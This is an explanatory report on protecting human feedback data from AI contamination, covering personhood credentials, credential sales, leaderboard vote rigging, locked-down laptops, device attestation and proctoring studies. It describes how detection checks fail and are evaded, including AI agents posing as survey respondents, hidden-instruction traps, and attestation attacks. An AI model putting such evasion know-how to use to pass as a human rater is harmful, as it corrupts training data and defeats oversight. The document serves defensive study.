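**Simultaneous events** rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. At a "pseudonym party", everyone gathers at the same hour and each person leaves with one credential. Idena runs an online version in which members solve puzzles at a fixed time, and it had several thousand members in April 2022. The main error is excluding people who are at work or looking after a child at that hour. Online, someone could also hire people to attend on their behalf or have an AI solve the puzzles.

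Of the four, chipped passports look the most practical for a labelling company, because many raters already own one and nobody has to build a new network of cameras or friends.

### Defining what a secure scheme must do

In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) aim to give such schemes a rigorous foundation. Their framework uses two kinds of credential. Trusted authorities issue personhood credentials, which cover uniqueness and basic attributes such as age. Individuals issue one another relationship credentials, which record reputation and real-world dealings.

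They state their goals as "ideal functionalities". In cryptography, this means imagining a perfectly honest go-between that does the whole job, then showing that an attacker can achieve no more against the real protocol. They formalise properties including resistance to Sybil attacks, authenticated personhood, and unlinkability, which means that nobody can connect a person's activity across settings. They then construct protocols from the two kinds of credential and zero-knowledge proofs.

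The attributes could be useful for feedback data. A hospital could certify that a rater works there as a nurse, and she could prove this to a labelling company without giving her name. But the framework assumes the issuing authorities can be trusted. If an issuer enrols somebody twice, through carelessness or for a bribe, both credentials will produce valid proofs.

### What developers gain

Suppose a developer takes the majority view of five raters, who are each right 80 percent of the time and make errors independently. The majority is then right 94 percent of the time. If one person runs three of the five accounts and gives the same answer on each, her answer always wins and accuracy falls to 80 percent, but the developer still sees a majority of five. A limit of one account per person prevents this if people do not lend their accounts.

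Personhood credentials would help vendors keep out raters dismissed for using chatbots for longer, since a new email address would no longer be enough to get back in. The privacy benefit is smaller, because a vendor normally needs a rater's name and bank details to pay her and so already knows much of what the credential hides.

The case for personhood credentials is stronger on open voting sites, where strangers rate models for free. Chatbot Arena is the best known. A visitor writes a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site turns millions of these votes into a ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports simulations on about 1.7 million past votes, in which a few hundred new votes were enough to improve a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*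 (2025) also found the ranking vulnerable, because voters can often work out which model wrote a reply. Chatbot Arena told the researchers that it knew of no actual attempt to rig the ranking. The site's defences may have changed since both papers appeared in January 2025.

A voting site would need to cap the votes from each credential, because one verified person could otherwise vote all day. With a cap of ten votes a day, 300 votes would take thirty people one day, or one person a month. The social network X had a similar aim when it required a unique phone number from each contributor to Community Notes, where contributors rate one another's fact-checks. But phone numbers are much easier to get in bulk than passports.

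### Credentials that change hands

A valid proof shows that somebody enrolled with the issuer, but someone else may now be using the key. In 2023, The Block relayed a report by the Chinese news site BlockBeats that people in China, who could not sign up for Worldcoin themselves, were buying iris scans taken in Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. A Worldcoin spokesperson acknowledged that people had received incentives to sign up for World IDs that went to someone else's app. The spokesperson put the number at "a few hundred instances", a company count that covers only the cases it noticed.

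According to CoinGape's *Worldcoin Faces Singapore Probe Over Illicit Account Sales*, Singapore's deputy prime minister later announced an investigation into seven people suspected of dealing in Worldcoin accounts and tokens. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* reports that in June 2026 the blockchain investigator ZachXBT alleged that a black market in verified accounts had undermined the project's purpose. This allegation does not establish how large the market is.

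Adler and colleagues argue that a limit of one credential per person makes sales rarer, because a seller gives up something she cannot easily replace. But the limit only deters people who have a use for the credential. Somebody who never visits a site that uses World ID loses little by selling hers for $30. At that price, the thirty credentials in the voting example would cost $900, a small sum for a company that wants its model to rank higher.

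Renting is probably a more serious problem for paid labelling than selling. A person who qualifies for a well-paid project could open an account, pass the checks and let somebody else do the work for a share of the wages. Certified attributes would make this worse, because an account with proof of a nursing job is worth more to rent. Adler and colleagues also foresee "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to AI systems. They compare this to existing services in which people solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, for a fraction of a cent each.

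One remedy is to check again, during the work, that the person present is the one who enrolled. World already sells a similar check for video calls. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents* describes how a Zoom participant uses a phone camera and an app to show that they are the person who enrolled at the orb. The company hosting the call decides when to ask for this proof. On a labelling platform, the same check would stop most people who buy credentials, since the seller would have to be available every time.

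A ten-second check before every one-minute comparison would lengthen the work by a sixth. If the platform instead checks a random 5 percent of tasks, the checks add an average of only half a second per task, and an account holder who is absent for 60 tasks has about a 95 percent chance of missing at least one check. But a holder who rents out her account can sit in the same room as the person doing the work and look into the camera when asked. Frequent checks also require frequent biometric scans, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to confirm a holder's identity repeatedly while protecting her privacy.

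As another deterrent, cryptographers have proposed tying the credential to a secret that the holder would hate to share, such as the key to her bank account. This discourages holders from selling their credentials outright, but it doesn't stop a rater who keeps hers from consulting a chatbot.

### Holders who authorise AI agents

In March 2026 World released a test version of AgentKit, which lets a verified person delegate a World ID to an AI agent. The company calls the result a "human-backed agent", according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that by June AgentKit worked with common coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In October World included it in a package for banks.

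Shops and banks have good reason to want delegated proofs, which help them distinguish a customer's assistant from a network of bots. But if a labelling platform asks only whether a verified human is behind an account, an agent can truthfully answer yes while producing the feedback itself. The platform would have to require proof directly from the person and refuse delegated proofs.

Other proposals specify what an agent may do. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), the owner signs a credential that names the agent, its permissions and the period they cover. In the paper's example, Alice allows an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a stricter system that checks the agent's authority before each transaction, then issues a single-use credential. The paper also lists rival schemes for agents that shop or pay, from Google, from Visa, and from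 OpenAI with Stripe.

A labelling platform could use such credentials to accept work from declared agents and keep it separate from human work. But a rater who wants to pass off an agent's judgements as her own has no reason to declare the agent. She can sign in, pass the face check and then let the agent work in her browser. Adler and colleagues discuss the same weakness on a dating site that bans AI delegates. They expect the site to have trouble spotting a user who hands her account to one after sign-up. They suggest looking for signs such as activity at all hours, but a labelling platform that did this would be guessing from behaviour again.

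A human approval step doesn't solve this either. Axios reports that the software companies Okta and Vercel are working with World on tools to verify that a real person approved certain actions by an AI system. A customer's approval may be all a bank needs for a transfer, but a rater who approves 400 AI verdicts in ten minutes has contributed very little judgement of her own.

### Regulators and iris scans

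Regulators in several countries have objected to how World enrols people. The most far-reaching recent decision came from Colombia's consumer and data protection authority, the SIC. According to ENTER.CO's *SIC confirma el cierre de World Foundation en Colombia*, the SIC permanently closed World's biometric operations in the country, and the decision cannot be appealed further. The SIC also ordered the companies to delete all the sensitive data they had collected there, including iris codes, and to have an independent body certify the deletion.

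The companies had argued that the codes were no longer personal data once encrypted, split up and spread across separate systems. The SIC answered that the data remain personal as long as the system can still identify somebody. It also found that users had not given fully free or informed consent, partly because the companies offered cryptocurrency in exchange for a scan.

Kenya's data protection commissioner similarly found that the token reward breached the rule that people must hand over their data voluntarily, according to Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another*. Tools for Humanity, World's main developer, had also failed to carry out a required privacy risk assessment. By January 2026, the commissioner had confirmed that the company had deleted the biometric data it collected from Kenyans.

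World has also met resistance in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal and South Korea, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity*. But some governments have lifted earlier restrictions, and World began scanning irises in Rome in January 2026. *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Yoti, another identity company, withdrew its app from sale to new Spanish users after Spain's data protection agency fined it €950,000 in a case about biometrics. An appeal could still bring the app back.

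The objection to payment could apply directly to labelling companies. If a small cryptocurrency reward can undermine free consent, requiring an iris scan for a job might undermine it even more. A company could reduce that risk by also accepting a passport-based credential.

### Prospects for use in labelling

World markets its products mainly for other purposes, including video calls, dating profiles, ticket sales and banking. The Block and The Indian Express list mostly investment firms as partners for the October launch, along with Zoom and other technology companies. None is known for selling feedback data. World says the package can protect banks from fraud, but in its press release it named no bank using the product and gave no price.

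A labelling company considering World ID would also have to think about who is behind it. Sam Altman co-founded both Tools for Humanity and OpenAI, which buys feedback data. Adler and colleagues' paper has three corresponding authors, two of whom worked at OpenAI when it was published, though the paper states that it endorses no particular system.

A vendor that pays raters by name could get most of the same protection without a personhood credential. It could read the chip in each rater's passport at sign-up, compare the photo with the rater's face, and repeat the face check at random times during the work.

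## Locked-down annotation environments

Locked-down annotation environments are devices or browsers that a vendor has restricted so that raters cannot use other programs, other websites or the clipboard during a task. They address a gap left by passport and face checks, which establish who is at the screen but not what else is open on it. The experiments on such restrictions come from survey research and small online writing jobs, so it is uncertain how well each result applies to a rater choosing between two replies.

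### From a request to a company laptop

The options run from weakest to strongest, judged roughly by how much control the vendor takes over the rater's computer:

1. **A request.** The instructions ask the rater not to use AI, sometimes with a warning that somebody will check.
2. **Blocked copy and paste.** A script on the page cancels the browser's copy and paste commands.
3. **Text as an image.** The page shows a picture of the text, so the rater has nothing to select.
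4. **Logging.** A script records keystrokes, pastes and every switch to another tab or window.
5. **Random screenshots.** A program on the rater's computer captures the desktop at unpredictable moments.
6. **A restricted browser.** The rater installs a browser that blocks other sites and programs until the task ends.
7. **A company-managed device.** The vendor lends the rater a laptop and decides what software it can run.

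Logging and screenshots block nothing by themselves. They deter people who expect somebody to look at the results.

There is less evidence for the stronger restrictions. Researchers have run trials of requests, images and blocked pasting. The evidence on screenshots is mostly anecdotal, such as the account of Bob, who checked other workers' desktops for ChatGPT tabs. Xu and Malkin (2026) suggest in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that survey platforms offer restricted browsers like those used for exams, but they did not test one.

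### Nine groups of workers in 2023

In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran the most systematic trial so far of the milder restrictions, reported in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. They randomly split 720 Prolific workers into nine groups of about 80 and required each worker to summarise a medical abstract in at least 100 words.

The groups differed in what workers were told about AI and in how easily they could copy text. Some workers received no request about AI. Others were asked indirectly, through a request for human responses in their own words. The rest were told not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that the researchers would be monitoring. Within each of these three sets, a third of the workers saw ordinary text, a third saw an image of the text, and a third could not copy or paste.

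A classifier like the one from the team's Mechanical Turk study then estimated the share of AI-written summaries in each group:

| Request | Ordinary text | Text as an image | No copy and paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The strictest combinations reduced estimated use from 27.6 percent to just under 16 percent, a fall of about 43 percent, which the paper rounds to half. Averaged over the other conditions, the image lowered estimated use by 7.6 percentage points, blocked pasting by 7.0 and the direct request by 5.8, so two sentences of instructions did nearly as much as a technical barrier. The indirect request lowered it by about 2 points, which could easily be chance. The individual figures are rough because each group had only 80 people, and the 95 percent interval for the unrestricted group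 runs from 21 to about 35 percent.

The researchers also asked workers afterwards whether they had used AI, and promised that their answer would not affect their pay. Among workers who saw ordinary text, 15.8 percent of those who had received no request said they had, compared with 3.0 percent of those who had received the direct request. The classifier's estimate of AI use fell much less, from 27.6 to 24.0 percent. The instruction may have discouraged workers from admitting AI use more than from using it. A vendor that has raters sign a declaration of unassisted work should expect the same problem.

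A third measure counted only near-certain signs of AI use: impossibly fast completion and the blank lines that ChatGPT's website added to some copied text. It found no AI use in the group that received a direct request and could not paste, although the classifier estimated AI use at 15.8 percent. Blocking pasting removes some of the evidence a vendor could use to detect AI.

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, as published in Communications of the ACM in 2025, suggests why hurdles work. Workers who admitted using AI spent 21.9 percent less time on the task overall, but the saving was not statistically significant when there was a hurdle. Hurdles such as an image or a paste block may therefore discourage AI use by reducing the time it saves.

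Restrictions can also affect the quality of honest work. The direct request led workers to keep about 6 percent fewer of the abstract's key terms, perhaps because they became wary of reusing its phrases. Summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40 percent of the key terms, compared with 31 percent for those it labelled as human.

ChatGPT began accepting images in September 2023, two months after the experiment, so a worker can now get around the image hurdle by giving it a screenshot. The researchers had warned that their estimates would not last, and they expected AI use to spread from writing to multiple-choice questions.

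### Blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk in 2025

Xu and Malkin ran a newer test in July and August 2025, with 250 Americans in five groups of about 50. Participants answered a short survey about drones and privacy, with multiple-choice and open questions. The researchers suspected AI use if a participant both copied survey text and pasted a passage from elsewhere, pasted text at least as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using AI.

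The rule flagged 8 percent of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The researchers asked another group of 50 Prolific participants to agree to complete the survey without AI, and the rule flagged none of them. That is encouraging, but the drop from four people to none was too small to rule out chance.

On Mechanical Turk, the researchers then disabled copying and pasting for another 51 people and estimated that at least 27.5 percent used AI. They used different detection methods for the two groups, so the two-thirds drop from the earlier estimate may not reflect a real fall in AI use. The first method relied on pasting, which was now impossible, so they inspected each response by hand.

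Self-reported AI use is the only measure available in the same form for both groups. It fell only from 38.8 percent (19 people) to 31.4 percent (16 people). If the researchers had counted every admission in the second group, as they did in the first, their estimate for that group would have been at least 31.4 percent. Some people who reported using AI may have been clicking at random, and some AI users surely denied it, so the true reduction could be large or close to zero.

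The block had other effects. In that group, 29.4 percent of participants gave low-quality responses, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. The survey also recorded no keystrokes for 13.7 percent of participants, which suggests that they had disabled or altered the script that blocked pasting.

Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copy and paste enabled and recording its use. They acknowledge that they had no ground truth for which answers came from AI. They also could not distinguish participants who used a chatbot to tidy their grammar from those who had it write the whole answer.

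It is unclear which platform better resembles paid feedback work. The Prolific figures are a somewhat better guide because raters on a long contract have more to lose than somebody earning $1.25 for a five-minute survey. But those raters also have more reason to use a chatbot if it saves them an hour a day.

### What logs and screenshots can show

Tab switches are a weak sign of AI use. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everybody who left the survey page at least as many times as there were open-ended questions. This agreed with their main rule for 79.9 percent of the 199 participants compared. However, flagging nobody would have agreed for 76.9 percent, because the main rule flagged only 46 people. Raters may also leave the page for legitimate reasons, such as checking a fact.

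Speed was no better at identifying AI use. Suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. The reviewers on the OpenAI project who look for suspiciously quick work could miss many AI users.

The Survey Data Quality Lab's *data quality hub*, a website that compares survey platforms, uses keystroke logs to check whether answers were typed manually. An answer counts as manually typed if the respondent presses at least one key and pastes nothing, and the text never grows by more than 50 characters without matching keystrokes. A separate check requires a median gap of more than 75 milliseconds between keystrokes, since faster typing suggests a program.

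A person who retypes a chatbot's answer passes all of these checks. Xu and Malkin doubt that many survey respondents do this, because retyping would save them no time. Their reasoning is weaker for expert feedback, where working out what is wrong with a legal argument may take half an hour and typing the critique only three minutes.

Random screenshots are better at finding raters who use AI than at finding the labels it affected. A hypothetical rater works 20 hours a week and makes one comparison a minute. A chatbot is visible on her screen for 15 seconds during every tenth comparison, or 2.5 percent of her working time. Software that takes six random screenshots an hour, or 120 a week, has about a 95 percent chance of capturing the chatbot at least once that week.

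But the screenshots will show the chatbot during only about three of the 120 assisted labels she makes that week. The vendor can dismiss her, but it can't tell which of her other labels to discard. For the same reason, a week with no incriminating screenshots is fairly good evidence that a rater doesn't often use a chatbot on that computer, but poor evidence about any particular label.

Xu and Malkin suggest recording the whole screen as a last resort, though they concede that people could still get around it. This would solve the sampling problem but intrude more on raters' privacy.

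### Agents that complete the task themselves

An AI agent can read a page, choose an answer and click it without a person copying or pasting any text. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* found few agents on most survey platforms, but a vendor still needs to know which restrictions would stop them.

In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran agents from three companies on their survey. With no restrictions, the Claude agent completed 17 of 30 runs and Perplexity's completed 21. With pasting disabled, Claude completed 18 and Perplexity none, because Perplexity's agent entered text by pasting. When the survey included a request that participants not use AI, Claude completed none and Perplexity completed 7. Gemini completed none in any condition. A simple request can be more effective against a commercial agent than against a person, as long as the company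 has trained the agent to follow it.

Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested a wider range of agents. They ran nine configurations 40 times each on a survey about AI, telling the agents to pose as people of a given age and sex. Three configurations used free models on a single powerful PC, two combined a free browser tool with a commercial model, and four were commercial products.

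No single check caught every agent, and Cloudflare's bot detection caught none. Paste logging caught two of the commercial products in every run and none of the other seven configurations. Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks, caught the other two commercial products every time but rarely caught most of the rest. One kind of hidden instruction, which the software could read but a person could not see, caught all five configurations built on the free browser tool and none of the commercial products.

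Together, paste logging, reCAPTCHA and that hidden instruction would have caught all 360 runs. This is a strong argument for combining checks, but the combination would probably work less well in practice, because Rilla and colleagues did not adapt the agents to pass the checks, and someone who builds an agent to earn money has a reason to do so.

Open-text answers distinguished agents from people best. The researchers converted answers into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then measured the distance between the average agent answer and the average human answer, adjusting for how much answers normally vary. All nine configurations were much further from people in their text than in their timing, mouse and clipboard behaviour, or self-ratings. The free models had the most human-like timing but the least human-like text. Because these distances are between averages, they do not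 give the error rate for a single answer.

Running costs are unlikely to deter people from using AI agents to complete surveys. The free models cost only electricity for anyone who already had the hardware, and the others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. Human participants had earned £0.75 for the same survey, more than eight of the nine configurations cost to run.

Some newer checks use tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI agents. One comes from *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026), which compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory. The respondent watches a short video in which four numbers appear one after another, then types them. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026), a study of contracts that also recruited through Prolific, reports that 98 percent of Prolific respondents passed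 this check, compared with 17 percent of agents in a benchmark of 240 agent runs.

As with detectors of AI-written text, false alarms make up a larger share of failures when agents are rarer. If agents run 10 of 1,000 sessions, about 8 agents and 20 people will fail. Before taking any action, a vendor could give a second video to everyone who fails.

*Brief Commentary*, an article on detecting agents, reports similar success with questions built around known weaknesses in how AI models process images. The questions caught 97.1 percent of 526 agents and wrongly flagged 4.1 percent of 1,007 people. Traditional attention checks caught 2.3 percent of agents. Vendors will need to keep testing such questions, because each new generation of models changes which ones work.

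Like most checks for agents, the video does not catch a rater who consults a chatbot in another window, because she watches it herself.

### How device attestation works

A restricted browser depends on the operating system, the software that controls the whole computer. An altered operating system can hide a running chatbot from the browser. Device attestation lets the vendor check the operating system remotely, using a security chip inside the computer.

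The chip holds a private key for signing statements, and its manufacturer issues a certificate for that key. The chip also has a register, a small piece of memory that holds a running fingerprint of the software the computer has started. Before each piece of start-up software runs, the previous piece computes its fingerprint and sends it to the chip, which updates the register:

R_new = H(R_old, fingerprint of the next program)

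H is a one-way function, like the one that produces pseudonyms in a personhood credential. Until the computer restarts, programs can only add to what is already in the register and cannot set it to a chosen value. An altered operating system therefore leaves a trace in the register before it can run and hide the alteration.

When the rater begins a session, the check has five steps:

1. The vendor's server sends the laptop a random number that it has never used before.
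2. The chip signs the random number together with the current value of the register.
3. The laptop returns the signature, the chip's certificate and a list of the software it started.
4. The server checks the certificate and signature, and makes sure that the random number is the one it sent. This prevents anybody from reusing an old answer.
5. The server recalculates the register from the list. If the result matches the signed value and every item is on the approved list, the session can begin.

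In the boiler example, the developer wanted to know that only the labelling program ran between 10:02 and 10:04. The signature directly shows only that the laptop started an approved operating system. For the rest, the vendor has to rely on its own knowledge that this version of the system runs the labelling program and blocks everything else.

The approved program can connect the rater's choice to the session by creating a fresh key on the laptop, having the chip certify it, and using it to sign each label. The developer then knows that the label passed through the approved program, but not who clicked or what that person had read beforehand.

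Attestation can also fail if a flaw in approved software lets somebody take control after start-up, because the register still holds the approved value. An attacker may also obtain a chip's private key. In 2019, Daniel Moghimi and colleagues recovered keys from an Intel system and an STMicroelectronics chip by measuring how long signatures took. Manufacturers can repair such flaws, and servers can reject affected keys, but only after somebody discovers the problem.

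In another attack, an altered computer forwards the server's random number to an unaltered one and returns that machine's signature as its own. Bryan Parno described this in 2008 as a cuckoo attack. A vendor that lends out laptops can defend well against it by recording which chip is in each machine and accepting labels only from a key on that machine. This is harder to do with raters' own computers.

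For most labelling projects, these attacks are probably not the main concern. They take skill, and a rater has a much simpler option.

### A phone beside the laptop

A rater can use her phone to photograph two replies on her locked-down laptop. A chatbot on the phone reads the picture and recommends one of them, and she selects it on the laptop. The log records that she stayed on the page, pasted nothing and chose after forty seconds. The laptop's attestation is valid and accurate.

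None of the seven restrictions on the laptop covers the annotator's phone. She can be asked not to use it, but nothing on the laptop can show whether she complied. Stronger software or cryptography does not help, because the laptop cannot observe the phone. Evidence about a second device has to come from someone or something observing the room, such as a supervisor or a camera.

A locked laptop can still reduce AI use by making it slower, as the hurdles seem to have done in 2023. The delay depends on the task. To get a summary from a chatbot on a phone, a worker has to photograph the abstract and retype the answer, which takes two and a half minutes for 100 words at 40 words a minute. In a preference comparison, the answer is a single click, so the phone adds only the few seconds needed to take a photo.

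The 43 percent fall in Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment is a poor guide to comparison tasks, because part of it probably came from the difficulty of getting text back into the form, and a comparison needs only a click. The effect of the direct request may carry over better, because it depended on workers' honesty or their fear of detection. But raters may take a warning about monitoring less seriously once they realise how little evidence a click leaves. They also have less reason to cheat, since an honest comparison may take only a minute.

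Only some of the findings on agents apply to comparison tasks, which have no text box. Paste logging has nothing to record, and there is no open text to analyse. In Rilla and colleagues' trial, paste logging caught Perplexity's Comet browser in all 40 runs, but no other check caught it in more than 18 percent of them. On a one-click task, that agent would have gone undetected most of the time. A vendor could insert the video check between comparisons, since that check does not depend on the task, but it would show only that a person was there when the video played.

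Asking raters for a short written explanation with each comparison would restore some of the lost evidence. Pasting or impossibly fast typing would be visible, and an agent would have to produce text that resembles a person's. But writing explanations would also lengthen a one-minute task and give raters a new reason to consult a chatbot, so it makes more sense to require them for only a sample of comparisons.

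A vendor could measure the effect of a locked laptop on comparisons without catching a single rater. It would assign raters at random to locked or ordinary laptops, give both groups the same items, and count how often their choices match those of the chatbot that raters are most likely to consult. Suppose unassisted raters agree with the chatbot on a share a of items, and copied labels always agree. If c is the contamination rate, the expected agreement is:

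agreement = a + c × (1 − a)

If a is 70 percent, a group with 20 percent contamination agrees with the chatbot on 76 percent of items, and a group with 10 percent contamination agrees on 73 percent. The vendor would need about 3,300 independent comparisons in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, and more in practice, because each rater's choices tend to be similar. The experiment would measure only the AI use that the lock prevents. If raters in both groups used their phones equally often, the difference would be zero, however high the contamination rate was.

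## Supervised and proctored labelling sessions

A vendor can watch a rater while she works and look for a phone beside her locked-down laptop. Exam organisers call this proctoring. No published trial appears to have tested proctoring on preference comparisons or other feedback data. The nearest evidence comes from exams and from experiments in which researchers had to keep one group from using AI.

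### What each observer can see

The simplest form of supervision is software that monitors the rater through a webcam. Proctorio, an exam product that runs in the browser, records video, sound and activity on the computer. It gives each candidate a suspicion level from 0 to 100, based on measures such as head and eye movement, noise, pasting and leaving the exam page. It also counts abnormalities, where the candidate differs from the rest of the group. That comparison could fail on a labelling project where many raters use phones, because frequent glances down would look normal.

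A live remote proctor watches a rater's video in real time. The proctor sees only what the camera shows, but can ask the rater to tilt the laptop or show the desk. In a supervised room, the supervisor sits with the raters, the vendor supplies the computers, and personal devices stay outside.

The camera angle limits both remote forms. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021), six staff members of the University of Twente reviewed recordings from a test. The reviewers could not see what students were doing from the chest down. When students filmed their rooms at the start, they often moved the camera too quickly or missed the desk. Some identity pictures were too unclear for the reviewers to recognise the student.

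| What there is to see | Software watching a webcam | Live remote proctor | Supervised room |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater's face | Usually | Usually, and she can ask for a better view | Yes, next to an identity document |
| Hands, lap and desk | Rarely | Only if the rater moves the camera | Yes |
| Other people nearby | If they are in the picture or audible | If they are in the picture or audible | Yes |
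| A phone | If it is in the picture | If it is in the picture | Yes, unless the rater hides it well |
| Programs on the computer | Some activity | Whatever the rater's screen shares | The vendor chooses them |

### A session from identity check to sealed output

Suppose a developer wants 1,800 preference comparisons made in a supervised room. Twelve raters can make them in one morning if each makes one a minute for three 50-minute blocks. The protocol below borrows several steps from a biology trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

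1. **Assignment.** A program assigns items and seats at random, so raters cannot choose easy items or sit beside a friend. Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician assign people to groups using a public source of random numbers, which lets outsiders check the result.
2. **Identity.** The supervisor reads the chip in each rater's passport and compares the photo with her face. She then gives the rater a pseudonym, which appears on the labels in place of her name. In the biology trial, these were names like "Wise Wolf".
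3. **Personal devices.** Raters leave phones, watches, earphones and bags in lockers outside the room. The supervisor also inspects glasses, because some contain a camera and speakers.
4. **Supplied computers.** Each laptop runs only the labelling program and connects only to the project's server.
5. **Work.** The supervisor walks around and watches hands and desks. If she sees something suspicious, she writes down the time and seat number. Filters on the screens prevent her from reading the answers.
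6. **Breaks.** The program locks all answers before each break, so a rater who goes to her locker can't come back and change one.
7. **Sealing.** At the end, the program computes a fingerprint of the file of labels. The supervisor signs the fingerprint together with her incident log. If anybody later changes a single choice, the file will no longer match.
8. **Mixing.** The vendor mixes the labels with others from remote raters before its analysts check them, so that the analysts can't favour the supervised ones. Hong and colleagues did this with laboratory samples from their two groups.

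The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the admission test for American law schools, took a similar approach to computers when it introduced digital exams in test centres. It supplied candidates with encrypted tablets because it did not think their own computers would be secure enough, according to a National Law Journal article that LSAT Blog quotes.

An incident log can be more useful than a random screenshot. If the supervisor logs a phone at seat 7 at 10:42, the developer can discard that rater's labels from the current block and keep everybody else's. A supervisor who works for the vendor, however, has some reason not to look too closely. The developer could send its own supervisor instead, and could also pay testers to try to smuggle in a phone. If supervisors caught all 20 out of 20 testers, the developer could be fairly confident that they catch at least 86 percent of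 people who try the same things.

### Six students told to cheat

Bergmans and colleagues tested Proctorio by paying 30 computer science students to take a mock exam at home. They asked six to cheat however they liked, preferably by technical means, and five to act nervously. The other 19 behaved as they would in a real exam.

Proctorio flagged none of the 30 students, six of whom had cheated. The researchers, knowing who had cheated, then adjusted the settings separately for each cheater, but three of the six still ranked outside the most suspicious fifth of the group. The human reviewers, who did not know the students' roles, caught one cheater, whom the system had locked out several times, but missed the other five, including one who had looked up answers on his phone. They also wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students.

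With only six cheaters, the true detection rates could be as high as 39 percent for the software and 58 percent for the reviewers. The cheaters also knew more about computers than most raters do and could plan together, but using a phone out of view of the camera requires no technical skill. The reviewers might have caught more cheaters if they had watched every recording in full, but they only spot-checked those that Proctorio rated least suspicious. They reported that watching a whole recording was so boring that they could not concentrate.

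When Motherboard asked Proctorio about the results, a spokesperson pointed to three other studies with larger and more varied samples. Those studies relied on surveys or on statistical estimates of how many people cheat, and none was a controlled experiment.

The reviewers' judgments would be a poor basis for dismissing anyone. If raters used AI in 100 of 1,000 sessions on a labelling project, reviewers with the same error rates would correctly accuse about 17 raters and wrongly accuse about 38.

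Most of the students nevertheless believed proctoring would prevent cheating. Bergmans and colleagues therefore compare proctoring to a placebo, which has some effect because people think it works. They suggest that a person watching a small group live, with no recording, would deter people equally well, but they did not test this.

### Exam scores with and without supervision

If supervision deters cheating, people should score lower on tests when somebody is watching. In *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments*, Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs (2020) pooled studies that compared the two conditions. People scored 0.20 standard deviations higher without supervision, with a 95 percent interval from 0.10 to 0.31. At that difference, an average unsupervised person would beat about 58 percent of supervised people. The gap was smaller on tests whose answers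 were hard to look up online. Chatbots have since made many more answers easy to get, so the gap may now be larger.

Some studies of university courses report bigger differences. Alessio, Malay and colleagues (2017) compared 147 students in different sections of an online course, and those with proctoring software scored 17 points lower on average. *Cheating in online courses* (Dendir and Maxwell, 2020) examined two courses before and after the university introduced webcam recording. Scores fell by an average of 10 to 20 percent, according to Bergmans and colleagues' review of earlier research.

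These drops are compatible with the Twente result, because software that catches almost nobody can still discourage students who expect it to catch them. But a student takes only a few exams in a course, while a rater may work every day for weeks. Once she has used her phone without consequences, she has less reason to worry about doing it again.

Remote proctoring is harder to compare with supervised rooms. The same review describes a study by Vazquez and colleagues of 974 economics students. In a classroom course, students without a supervisor scored 11 to 15 percent higher than those with one. In an online course, the gap between students with and without a web-based proctor was 5 percent on one exam and 0.8 percent on another. Vazquez and colleagues attribute the larger gap to classroom students helping one another, which people working alone at home could not do as easily, so it may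 not mean that supervisors in a room prevent more cheating. The review also cites a 2017 study of more than 14,000 people, in which scores under remote and in-person supervision were very similar.

Supervising some of the work may be enough to discourage cheating on the rest. *Comparing Proctored and Unproctored Cognitive Ability Testing in High‐Stakes Personnel Selection* reports on 537 candidates for the Norwegian Armed Forces, who took one test unsupervised at home and two sets of tests under supervision. The home results agreed with the supervised results about as well as the supervised results agreed with each other. This may be because candidates who expect a supervised test gain little by cheating on an earlier one.

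A labelling company could use this design by bringing each remote rater into a supervised room for one morning. Suppose a rater agrees with a popular chatbot on 70 percent of comparisons when she works unassisted. If she copies half her labels from it at home, she will agree with it on about 85 percent there. With about 120 comparisons in each setting, the company would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If she copies only a fifth, the company would need about 850 in each setting, which would take nearly six mornings in the room.

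### Two exam bodies move candidates back to test centres

Two large exam bodies have recently decided that remote proctoring is not secure enough for most candidates. One of them, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students, stopped selling most remote on-demand exams in November 2025. Since March 2026 it has also held its scheduled exams in test centres, except in countries where it has none. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* cites concern about security "as technology evolves", without naming AI. According to The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*, ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that cheating methods were advancing faster than safeguards. One student told the newspaper that a friend had photographed exam questions and given them to a chatbot.

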